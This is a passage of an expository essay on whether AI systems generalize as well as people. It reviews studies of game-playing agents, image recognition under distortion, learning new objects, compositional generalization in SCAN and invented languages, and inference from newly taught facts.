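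They also point out that good designers tailor games to human abilities and common sense. Commercial games are therefore full of the cues that Dubey and colleagues removed, and a system might fail at these games because it lacks human priors, not because it generalizes poorly from what it knows. Purpose-built abstract games such as ARC-AGI-3 avoid some of this problem.

The closest thing to the proposed test so far is *AI GameStore*, by Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026). They used a language model to build simplified versions of 100 popular games from the two stores, and human players checked and corrected the results. They compared seven models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 106 people. People and models each got two minutes of game time per game, but for the models the game paused every second while they chose their next moves.

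The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. This is a geometric mean that counts any score under 1% as 1%, so very low scores pull it down a lot. A model that got 1% on 35 games and 27% on the other 65 would average about 8.5%. The actual results were similar, with the models making almost no progress on 30–40% of the games and usually reaching 10–30% of the human level on the rest, though they beat the median person on a few easy ones.

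Slow reactions don't seem to be the main cause, since the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games. They had the most trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out unclear rules. In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026), thirteen mostly newer models had to write programs to play 16 games, and averaged only 0.155 on the paper's combined score. That is a different skill from playing a game directly, because the finished program has to do the playing.

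Knowing a game doesn't guarantee success either. *Playing With AI* (2026) tested language models on Zork, a famous text adventure from 1977 that they had probably read about in training. The models often repeated commands that had already failed and didn't learn from their mistakes across sessions.

### From one game to the next

Matching people after two hours of Breakout shows almost nothing about how an agent would learn another game. EfficientZero V2 starts each of the 26 games in Atari 100k with fresh weights, so its results come from 26 separate learners. The benchmark limits the practice needed for an original task (*n* in the earlier formula, *n* + *km*) but doesn't measure the extra practice needed for each new one (*m*).

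In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested EfficientZero V2 on seven block games like those EMPA played and compared it with recordings of 32 people learning the same games. They designed three easier practice levels for each game and tried 256 settings of the agent, but it still needed orders of magnitude more experience than people to start winning. Once it had learned a level, it could win again in a median of 40 steps, close to the 32 that people needed. An agent can therefore score highly on Atari, as EfficientZero V2 does, and still learn unfamiliar games much more slowly than people.

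Language models trained to reason before answering came much closer to human performance. Botos and colleagues tested eight such models, which learned only in context, from the record of play. On the levels they won, the models took a similar number of steps to a first win as people did. People won 75% of levels, the best model 65% and the smallest 11%.

Models that won quickly didn't always make good use of what they had learned. On a second attempt at a level, some replayed their first winning route move for move, even after describing a shorter one. The smaller models also failed to react when moving characters turned up in different places. This habit was weaker in larger models of the Qwen family and nearly absent in the DeepSeek models, so it doesn't seem to be a fixed limit of the method.

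These results cast doubt on a claim in *Language and Thought* (2025), a philosophy paper, that no AI system can learn a new video game as fast as humans do. The paper adds that such a system would disprove the claim. The models in *Reason to Play* don't disprove it, because they received text descriptions of the board and general hints about such games, and nobody outside the developers knows whether these games were in their training data. They learned at near-human speed, but models did poorly in *AI GameStore*, where they had to work from screenshots of more varied games.

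A direct way to test transfer would be to train a system on one game, keep what it had learned, and measure how much practice it needed for the next. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on a single game improved a language model's results on unseen games and on planning tasks outside games. So training on one game can transfer, but the improvement alone doesn't show whether a person would have transferred more of what they learned.

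Transfer can also mean pursuing a new goal in the same game. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) conjectures that a competent player of Frostbite, another Atari game, could switch to a different goal, such as losing as fast as possible, with little or no extra practice. EfficientZero V2's predictions of what happens next would still be useful for the new goal, but it would have to relearn its estimates of reward and its suggested actions, which were based on the old score. Atari 100k doesn't measure how long that would take.

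## Recognizing objects in unfamiliar images

Image recognition tests robustness more directly than video games do, because researchers can change the pictures while keeping the question the same. Most experiments start from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos sorted into 1,000 categories. By the late 2010s, neural networks had caught up with people on ImageNet's own test photos, but they recognized the objects differently.

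### The cat with elephant skin

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, detect small patterns such as edges and combine them into larger ones. Researchers commonly assumed that these networks ended up recognizing objects by their shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption with images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, produced images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four CNNs sorted 1,280 of these images into 16 categories. The instructions to people favored neither shape nor texture.

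When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, matched the shape in 22.1% of such answers, and it classified the cat as an Indian elephant.

A network can do fairly well on ImageNet using texture alone. One altered version of ResNet-50 could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of a cat, and couldn't use their arrangement. It still put the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of photos, compared with 92.9% for the original network.

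Geirhos and his co-authors then made texture useless as a cue by repainting every ImageNet photo in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photos got only 16.4% of the repainted ones right, again counting its top five guesses. One trained on repainted photos got 79% of those right, and 82.6% of ordinary photos. It chose shape over texture 81% of the time. Although it hadn't trained on any of the distortions the researchers tried, such as noise and changes of contrast, it coped with all of them except blur better than the first network did.

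The two networks generalized very differently despite having the same design and the same number of training images. This supports the idea that generalization is a separate ability from sample efficiency, but it isn't conclusive because the second network was ten points worse on ordinary photos. A third network, trained on both sets and then fine-tuned on ordinary photos, slightly outperformed the original on ImageNet. It also worked better as the basis for a system that locates objects in a scene, though it had twice as many images to learn from. In both cases, the researchers had to know which cue to scramble.

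### Why an ordinary test misses the shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate the problem by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons could appear anywhere, because it had learned their locations instead of their shapes.

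At least three rules fit the training images: going by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller. Researchers usually split one collection of images at random into a training set and a test set. Position and size then predict the answer equally well in both sets, so all three rules score highly, and a larger test set of the same kind wouldn't separate them. The position rule fails when the objects are moved around, and the pixel-counting rule fails when their sizes are varied.

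A CNN would not have learned the position rule, because it is built to treat a pattern the same way anywhere in the image. This simple bias prevents that shortcut, but a CNN can still learn others, such as relying on texture.

Shortcuts also cause failures in practice. One network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to help predict whether a patient had it.

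Animals take shortcuts too. Rats in a maze once seemed to distinguish subtle colors that their eyes can barely detect, but researchers found that they were smelling the paint. People recognize objects faster in their usual surroundings, but Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that unfamiliar or missing surroundings affect people's answers much less than a network's. People and networks therefore differ in how much they rely on such cues.

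### Effective robustness

From about 2019, researchers built a series of harder tests for networks trained on ImageNet. ImageNet-C adds blur, noise, simulated weather and digital artifacts to the original test photos, at five strengths. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions, from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. Other sets replace the photos with sketches, paintings or sculptures. Networks that did well on ImageNet often did much worse on these tests. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) recounts that accuracy fell even on ImageNetV2, a set of new photos gathered in nearly the same way as the originals. In comparisons from those years, people far outperformed networks on distorted images.

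Effective robustness separates a gain on such tests from a general improvement in accuracy. Researchers first plot many ordinary networks by their accuracy on the original test, P, and on the shifted test, Q. They fit a line, β, that predicts the second accuracy from the first. A network's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

$$\rho = \text{acc}_Q - \beta(\text{acc}_P)$$

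Suppose that ordinary networks with 70% accuracy on the original test get 40% on the shifted one, and those with 80% get 55%. Each extra point on the original test then goes with 1.5 points on the shifted test, so a network with 76% should get 49%. If it gets 62%, its effective robustness is the 13-point difference. Suppose its developers had instead raised its original accuracy to 84% and its shifted accuracy to 61%. Its shifted accuracy would be almost as high, but its effective robustness would be zero, because an ordinary network with 84% on the original test should also get 61% on the shifted one.

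This calculation needs only two accuracies, so researchers can apply it to people as well as networks. But it doesn't hold training data fixed, as the definition of generalization quality requires. A network can score above the line because it learned better rules or because its training data already included images with the same shift.

### Training on the web

Robustness scores improved when developers trained networks on images from across the web. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, uses one network to convert an image into a list of numbers and another to do the same for a caption. Training makes the two lists similar when the image and caption belong together. To classify a photo, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each category. It did much better on the older tests than networks trained on ImageNet.

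Li and colleagues question whether this was better generalization. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, and easily found noisy, blurred and compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C. A network trained on such a collection may do well on ImageNet-C because its training images included similar distortions. The same doubt applies to scaling in general, but for images, researchers can test it by inventing distortions that the web is unlikely to contain.

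Li and colleagues invented six image distortions. They rebuilt a photo as a mosaic of other photos, redrew it in bent vertical lines, shifted strips of it like a digital glitch, brightened and darkened it in a checkerboard pattern, or covered it with geometric shapes or with small patches of other photos ("stickers"). On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, these pictures were about 70 away from LAION's web images, compared with 40 for ImageNet-C. The task was to choose among 16 categories, so guessing would score about 6%. Nineteen students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and earned bonuses for accuracy. The table gives percentages averaged over five strengths of distortion.

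| | Mosaic | Glitch | Lines | Stickers | Shapes | Checkerboard | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet only) | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 7.0 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 19.9 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 29.1 | 34.3 | 53.1 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 38.1 | 60.9 | 84.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 36.5 | 54.2 | 80.1 | 54.1 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 35.7 | 40.4 | 63.4 | 55.2 |
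| EVA-G (large vision network) | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 53.4 | 81.0 | 97.2 | 67.5 |

ResNet-50 did far worse than people on every distortion, as in the older comparisons. The general-purpose models, both from 2024, beat the average person overall, and the specialized network beat even the best person. People did relatively well on the mosaic and glitch distortions, where a viewer has to grasp the whole picture despite misleading details.

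The overall ranking depends partly on how strong each distortion was. Li and colleagues tuned the strengths so that either people or one particular network would fall to chance at the hardest level, and different settings could have produced different averages. The pictures were also distorted versions of ImageNet test photos, and the specialized networks had trained on other ImageNet photos. The kinds of object and the way photographers frame them were therefore familiar to the networks, and only the distortions were new.

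Some of the networks probably beat people by using the background. At the highest strength, stickers hide more than 90% of the object, but certain networks still identify it, apparently from the background still visible. This shortcut can mislead a network when the setting is unusual, such as a cow on a beach, but it makes the network more robust here because the stickers hide the object while leaving it in its usual setting.

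Evidence supports both sides of the dispute over web data. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned one large network on 336,000 images with the new distortions, its average score rose from 57% to 88%, so having seen a distortion before helps a lot. But without this training, several networks matched or beat people on distortions they had almost certainly never seen, so prior exposure can't easily explain their performance.

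Web data alone doesn't guarantee robustness. A large network that started from CLIP, which was trained on web images and captions, scores 88.3% on ordinary ImageNet photos, and BEiT-v2-L, which trained only on ImageNet photos, scores 87.4%. On the new distortions, they score 57.8% and 47.7%, which suggests that web data helped. But ConvNeXt-B, a smaller network that also started from web images and captions, scores 87.6% on ordinary photos and only 42.3% on distorted ones.

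Newer models also describe ordinary scenes well. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares people's descriptions of images with those from a decade of AI systems. On a well-known public set of images, systems that predate multimodal language models produced descriptions about as good as the lowest-ranked human ones. On a second set, chosen because the models were unlikely to have seen it in training, theirs were significantly worse. Multimodal language models described the second set much as people did. This is evidence that their skill extends to new images, though not to distorted or misleading ones.

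### Different mistakes

Two viewers can have the same accuracy and fail on different images. Researchers measure this with error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which both viewers are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose a person and a network each get 80 of 100 images right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on about 64 images and both wrong on about 4, so $p_e$ is 0.68. If both are wrong on 10 images, both are right on 70, so $p_o$ is 0.80 and κ is 0.375. A κ of 1 would mean they fail on exactly the same images.

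On the LAION-C distortions, κ between people and networks never rose much above 0.45. Li and colleagues note that Geirhos's group found about the same range for older networks in 2021. The newer networks were much more accurate, but their mistakes were no more human-like. Only one person judged each image, so we can't tell from these results how often two people would have made the same mistake.

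Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, made that comparison by reanalyzing the images and human answers from the 2021 study. Because nobody can list everything a person has seen, they measured how unusual a distortion is by how much it lowers human accuracy. They converted each accuracy *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which spreads out values near 100%, and divided the drop by the normal variation on undistorted images. For example, a fall from 95% to 80% is a drop of about 1.56 on this scale, which is about three times the normal variation if that variation is 0.5. By this measure, a distortion that people handle easily counts as mild, even if it looks nothing like the images a network was trained on.

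Even under mild distortion, almost every network matched people less closely on which images were hard than people matched each other. CLIP and a similar model, BLIP, were the most consistently human-like. CNNs made fairly human-like errors under mild distortion, but under heavy blur or noise their agreement with people fell almost to zero. Xu and colleagues did not test recent chat models.

A network that makes different mistakes from people doesn't necessarily generalize worse, but its failures are harder for people to anticipate. Xu and colleagues also found that human accuracy varied less from one kind of distortion to another. The LAION-C results don't clearly show this difference. The average person's scores span 42 points from the easiest distortion to the hardest, and GPT-4o's span 44.

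### Adversarial images

Ordinary distortions aren't aimed at any particular network, but adversarial images are. An attacker with access to a network's weights calculates, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it slightly would make the network's error worse. In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker then changes every value by the same tiny amount, ε, in the harmful direction:

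$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

Here *x* is the image, *y* is the correct answer, and *L* is the network's error. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose changing any one value by one brightness step can lower the network's score for "cow" by 0.0001. If the effects add up, changing all the values in the harmful direction lowers the score by about 15, which could easily change the answer. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.04. A network can therefore classify an image correctly despite a lot of random noise and still fail on an altered version that looks identical to the original.

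Some of these failures may be another case of shortcut learning. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the cues that networks learn from their training images include fine patterns that people can barely see. An attacker who changes such a pattern removes evidence the network relies on, but a person still sees the same cow.

High scores on LAION-C don't rule out vulnerability to adversarial images, because nobody optimized LAION-C's distortions against the networks being tested. Gwern observed that adversarial images were still as effective in 2024 as a decade earlier, which suggests that gains in ordinary robustness had not removed the problem.

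### Learning a new object from six pictures

The tests so far use familiar categories, so they don't measure how quickly anyone learns a new one. For *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) generated 64 pairs of unfamiliar 3D objects. Seventy people learned to tell the objects in a pair apart. On each of 100 trials, an image appeared for a fifth of a second, the participant pressed one of two keys, and the screen showed whether the answer was right. The object's position, size, angle and background changed every time, and no image appeared twice.

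People had to guess on the first trial, but they were right 65% of the time on the second. They reached 75% accuracy after about four images and 90% of their final accuracy after about six. By the last trial, they were right 87% of the time. Accuracy averaged only about 65% on the hardest tenth of pairs.

Lee and DiCarlo compared them with 2,408 simple learning models. Each used a CNN that had trained on ImageNet to turn the picture into a list of numbers, **x**. It multiplied these by a set of weights, **w**, to score each answer, and after feedback it adjusted only those weights:

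$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} + \beta\mathbf{x}$$

The models differed in which CNN and layer supplied **x** and in how they calculated β, the size of the adjustment, from the feedback. The choice of CNN layer accounted for 99.8% of the variation in how closely the models matched people's learning curves, and the rule for β accounted for less than 0.1%. For these simple rules, what a model had learned beforehand affected the match far more than how it learned the new objects, as we would expect if Knoche's account is right.

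Every model did worse than people in the first five trials, but many equaled or beat them by the end of the 100 trials. The best model averaged 88% over the whole experiment, about the same as people did late in learning, but five people did significantly better than it, averaging 92%.

In a second experiment, people saw a single view of each object, repeated over ten trials, and then had to recognize altered versions. They were almost perfect when the object moved, rotated within the picture, changed contrast or appeared on a new background. The models that had best matched people in the first experiment did worse than people when Lee and DiCarlo blurred the image, added noise, deleted parts of the object or changed its size. In this experiment, people were both more sample-efficient and more robust than those models.

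That advantage may be smaller against current networks. The models relied on CNNs trained on ImageNet, which perform poorly on blurry or noisy images, while networks trained on web images have had many such examples. People also had more practice than the models. According to an earlier version of the study, *An empirical assay of view-invariant object learning in humans*, they completed four warm-up tasks with similar objects, and half of them went on to learn at least 61 of the 64 pairs. The models learned each pair from scratch. Some of people's lead in the first five trials may therefore come from what they learned on earlier pairs, which would itself be a form of transfer.

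## Combining known words into new instructions

Someone who has just learned a word for a new object can immediately use it in sentences nobody has said before. This is an everyday example of compositional generalization. Language is convenient for testing this ability because a researcher can choose which combinations of words a learner sees and which to save for the test.

### The argument from systematicity

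Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. They argued that thought has it too, since anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.

They contrasted this with learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist could memorize how to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and still not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like that in their grammar, although they do in their vocabulary. For example, a person can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".

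Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by arguing that the mind builds thoughts from reusable parts. If it stores the thought that John loves the girl as something like loves(John, girl), it already has everything it needs for loves(girl, John). A neural network might represent the first sentence as a single pattern of activity with no separate part for John, so being able to represent one sentence doesn't guarantee that it can represent the other. They accepted that a neural network could run a system of symbols, but said that the symbols, not the network running them, would then explain the systematicity.

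They were therefore asking for an explanation, not just for good performance. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the difference with a language of only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker who had memorized all four would make no mistakes, but a list doesn't explain why every speaker knows all four rather than only three. We can compare how well people and AI systems generalize without that explanation, by testing whether a learner that handles some combinations also handles the rest.

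### Learning to jump

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a test of this called SCAN. It has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands, and the learner has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. Take "jump opposite left after walk around left":

1. "Walk around left" means turning left and taking a step, four times: LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK.
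2. "Jump opposite left" means turning to face backward and then jumping: LTURN LTURN JUMP.
3. "After" puts the second part first, so the answer is the eight actions from step 1 followed by the three from step 2.

A learner that has found the rules can apply them to any command. If *T* stands for "translate", some of the rules are

$$T(x\ \text{twice}) = T(x)\,T(x), \qquad T(x\ \text{after}\ y) = T(y)\,T(x)$$

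Lake and Baroni tested 180 recurrent network designs, which read a command one word at a time and then write out the actions. In each experiment, they held back different commands from training.

| Commands held back for the test | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Every longer command that includes "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Every command that needs more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
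| Every longer command that includes "jump" | 1.2% |

The random split was easy because the pieces of the test commands had already appeared in training. "Jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" might be new as a whole, but each half appeared in 83 training commands, so a network could succeed by joining familiar halves. One network trained on only 4% of the commands, about 840, got 93% of the others right.

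In the "jump" experiment, the training data included "jump" only as a one-word command. It included "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination, but nothing in it showed that "jump" was the same sort of word. Inside one network, the representations of "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73, on a scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. The command closest to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. "Turn left" was easier because its action, LTURN, also appears in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left".

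After the "turn left" training, one network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but, oddly, failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left".

The networks did poorly on long commands partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced them to continue to the correct length, the best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Even then, its accuracy was 96% on commands that needed 24 actions but 23% on those that needed 48.

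SCAN is good evidence that a network can learn from little data and still generalize poorly. The same kind of network that learned from 840 commands failed almost completely when it had to use a known word in a new way. SCAN is weaker evidence of a human advantage, because Lake and Baroni didn't give people the test. They also conceded that the test might be unfair, since the networks had little reason to treat "jump" like "walk", whereas an English speaker already knows that both are verbs. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) also objects that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalization.

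A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), instead tested networks on new arrangements of familiar words. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks generalized considerably better on these tests but still didn't learn the underlying rules. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a network that did much better on SCAN because its designers made it process sentence structure separately from word meanings. People supplied this useful assumption, as they did for image networks that treat a pattern the same way anywhere in a picture.

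### Practicing on invented languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to have a network learn such assumptions for itself. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network on thousands of tiny invented languages. Each language has four words for colored circles and three function words that repeat or rearrange the circles around them. Here are eight of the 14 study examples for one language:

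| Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|
| dax | yellow |
| fep | red |
| blicket | pink |
| gazzer | green |
| dax wif | yellow yellow yellow |
| fep zup dax | red yellow red |
| dax kiki blicket | pink yellow |
| blicket kiki fep wif | red red red pink |

"Wif" repeats the previous color three times, "zup" puts the color before it on both sides of the color after it, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. "Gazzer" appears only on its own, like "jump" in SCAN. A test question might be "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". The part after "kiki" comes first and gives yellow yellow yellow, then the part before it gives green red green. The answer has six circles, and no answer in the study examples has more than four.

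Training repeats the following steps:

1. A program invents a language by choosing its words and rules at random.
2. It generates 14 study examples and 10 questions.
3. The network receives a question and all the study examples as one long input, then produces an answer.
4. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make the target answer more likely.

In symbols, training looks for weights, *w*, that minimize

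$$\mathbb{E}_{G}\left[-\log p_w(y \mid x, S_G)\right]$$

where *G* is a random language, *S_G* is its study examples, *x* is a question and *y* is the target answer. Ordinary training on SCAN has no *S_G*, so a network can store the meaning of "walk" in its weights. Here, "dax" might mean yellow in one language and "repeat" in the next, so the network has to work out meanings from the examples in front of it. After training, the weights stay fixed and the network learns each new language in context.

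The network was a transformer, the design behind current language models, but with only 1.4 million weights. It was trained 50 times on each of 100,000 languages, which did not include the test language.

Lake and Baroni gave the same test language to 30 people online. Participants learned the function words one at a time, practiced on the study examples with feedback, and then answered 10 new questions with the examples still on the screen. The researchers excluded five people for inattention. They also dropped answers from any stage in which a participant hadn't reproduced the study examples within three attempts, so the human results describe people who had learned the examples.

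| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any study answer | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave one circle for every word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors on the swapping word that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

These figures come from the most systematic of ten training runs, with answers drawn at random according to the network's own probabilities. When it always gave its most likely answer, this network got every question right, and the ten runs averaged 92.9%. An earlier specialized network, in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019), had also beaten people on the simplest part of a similar test.

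The human-like errors are less surprising given that Lake and Baroni deliberately mixed these kinds of mistakes into the training answers, at about the rate people made them.

They also adapted the method to SCAN by shuffling the meanings of words during training. A standard transformer got more than 99% of the "jump" commands wrong, while one trained this way got 0.22% wrong. But it failed on every command in the test of longer sequences.

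### The limits of practice

The test language was new, but it came from the same family as the 100,000 practice languages. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 other languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside for checking the network. Apart from the choice of words and colors, 179 of the 200 used a combination of rules that had already appeared in training. A network could therefore do well by recognizing a familiar set of rules and working out what each word stood for.

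Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a closely related version of the network that had been trained only on correct answers. They kept the original test language and its study examples but randomly generated 100 new questions. The network answered 51 correctly no matter which words stood for which colors, failed 25 under every assignment, and got the other 24 right under only some assignments.

Goodale and Mascarenhas looked closely at one question, "dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif" in the example language. Lake and Baroni's network had mastered the same question with "gazzer" in place of "dax". That version is easier in one respect, because all six circles in the answer are green and the network can't put them in the wrong order. With "dax", the network gave the intended answer only 46% of the time, or 64% when they shuffled the study examples, as Lake had suggested. Some of the other answers fit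 a second reading of the question, and accepting those would raise the figures to 70% and 86%. But the color of the held-out word shouldn't matter on any reading. With the examples in their usual order, the network was right 62% of the time when that word meant green and 16% when it meant yellow.

The clearest failures came from changing the rules. In training, every function word produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a word that meant "repeat three times", but not one that meant "repeat nine times" or "repeat once". It may have failed at nine because it had never practiced writing answers that long, but that can't explain the failure at one. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a new network without any rules of length four, and it couldn't reliably learn "repeat four times", although it had practiced with three and five.

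Lake and Baroni found that their networks learned 26 rules that had never appeared in training, with over 99% accuracy, so the networks hadn't simply memorized a list of rules. However, all 26 were as long as the longest training rules, and each question used only one rule at a time.

Lake and Baroni write that their method works when a new language resembles the practice languages, but that it won't by itself enable a standard network to generalize beyond them. The dispute is partly about whether success within those limits answers Fodor and Pylyshyn. Goodale and Mascarenhas think it doesn't, because showing that a network can become systematic through practice doesn't explain why human minds always are.

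The argument for giving networks practice is that people may need it too. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, review work in which networks overcame some of their traditional weaknesses to a degree once training rewarded the relevant skills and let them practice. They think language models benefit from something similar, because predicting text from many sources gives them varied practice. Lake and Baroni point out that children get better at learning words as they grow, and that people spend years at school learning mathematics and logic. But they admit that no child learns from a stream of randomly generated grammars.

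In the earlier formula, *n* + *km*, the 100,000 practice languages are part of *n*, and the 14 study examples are *m*. Practice made *m* as low for the network as for people, which supports Knoche's view that much of the human lead comes from earlier learning. But a small change to the rules took the network outside what it had practiced, which is closer to the pattern Patel describes. These studies did not test people on the changed rules. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly expect people would have no trouble with "repeat four times", and it is hard to disagree, but people already know how to count before they start.

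### Human habits and limits

People got about a fifth of the answers wrong in Lake and Baroni's test, even with the study examples in view. Their mistakes suggest that they bring expectations about language to the task. To see these expectations more directly, Lake and Baroni asked 29 people to guess the meanings of seven invented instructions without seeing any examples. Eighteen people gave one circle for each word, 23 kept the circles in the order of the words, 27 gave every instruction a different meaning, and 17 did all three.

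These habits help when a new language works as expected and cause errors when it doesn't. A word like "kiki", which reverses the order, goes against one of them.

But people are flexible about these habits. In a further experiment, 22 participants usually assumed that a new word had a new meaning (in 68% of their answers), but they did so less often after seeing counterexamples or when more colors were available. A network that had learned the habit from human answers in the earlier experiments applied it 98% of the time, regardless of the circumstances. It could match people's flexibility only after training on their answers in the new experiment. The comparison puts the network at a disadvantage, because it could not account for how many colors were available.

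People also struggle with deeply nested combinations of words. Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss the sentence "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is grammatical, but most readers can't follow it. They attribute the difficulty to limited memory rather than to a gap in people's knowledge of grammar, and note that people easily follow a long chain such as "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". If limited memory excuses people's failures, it might also excuse some of the networks' failures on long sequences, but it wouldn't excuse a network whose answers depend on whether a word means green or yellow.

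### More data or more variety

Early results on SCAN suggested that variety matters more than repetition. In the original "jump" experiment, the network saw the one-word command roughly 10,000 times, about a tenth of its 100,000 training steps, and learned almost nothing about how to combine it with other words. Lake and Baroni then kept the share at a tenth but included some longer commands with "jump". Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands was 38% when training included eight different longer commands, and 88% when it included 32. The network could learn to use the word, but it needed many more demonstrations than a person presumably would.

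*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with images. Models' accuracy fell by 27–95% on attribute combinations missing from training, and more images of the same combinations didn't solve the problem. Models improved when the training set contained more distinct attributes or more ways of combining them, even when the number of images stayed the same. In the earlier example of cows and camels, this would mean adding black cows and white camels instead of more photos of brown cows.

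More varied training data does not always improve generalization. Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced a training mix dominated by short rules with an even mix of rule lengths from two to eight, and the network struggled to generalize at all.

More recent work applies the idea to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. *CompoWorld* (2026) compares fine-tuning a Qwen model on 1,000 recorded tasks that each took place in a single software environment with fine-tuning it on 1,000 that each combined several. Training on the combined tasks led to better results in all four comparisons. On the AutomationBench benchmark, the model scored 33.3 after combined training and 12.8 after single-environment training. On τ³-Banking, it scored 17.5 and 9.6, and single-environment training left it slightly worse than before. The combined tasks were also more complex and more varied, so the improvement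 may not come from practice at combining things. The scores are still low, which shows that a 2026 model can have great difficulty with tasks of this kind.

Lake and Baroni's 2023 tests of two OpenAI models allow only a rough comparison between generations and don't isolate the effect of model size. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5 only when the study examples were sorted from short to long, getting 58% of the answers right compared with 27%. With the examples in random order, GPT-4 got 14% and GPT-3.5 got 17%. Both models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

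Reasoning step by step might address a different weakness, which is that Lake and Baroni's small network answers without first writing out a rule and checking it against the examples. Woydt and colleagues found that in the language where it did worst, getting only 41% of the answers right, the network confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "three times", even though the study examples contained enough information to catch the mistake. They argue that a system needs to propose rules, test them and correct them, and they see promise in language models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The reasoning models that learned block games almost as quickly as people are consistent with this view, although those games also required exploration and planning. Woydt and colleagues leave open whether larger reasoning models will become reliably systematic without training designed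 for that purpose.

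## Drawing inferences from newly learned facts

A person and a network can study the same new facts, even though they can't have the same full learning history. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland (2025) taught people and language models a few invented facts, then tested them on what the facts imply.

### Ranking five chess players

The facts were about the supposed chess skills of Einstein, Elvis Presley and three US presidents (Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy). The researchers ranked the five from best to worst in an invented order, such as Lincoln, Einstein, Roosevelt, Presley, Kennedy. Learners studied only the four neighboring pairs, always with the same name first. For example, they might judge whether "Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein" and "Lincoln is worse at chess than Einstein" were true, but they never saw that pair with Einstein's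 name first. With two statements for each pair, there were eight training items.

The test had 40 true-or-false questions, so guessing would score 50%. The questions covered all ten pairs in both orders. Eight repeated the training items and eight reversed them, as in "Einstein is worse at chess than Lincoln". The other 24 required a chain of facts. For example, if Lincoln is better than Einstein and Einstein is better than Roosevelt, then Lincoln is better than Roosevelt. Every chain included at least one fact that learners had to reverse.

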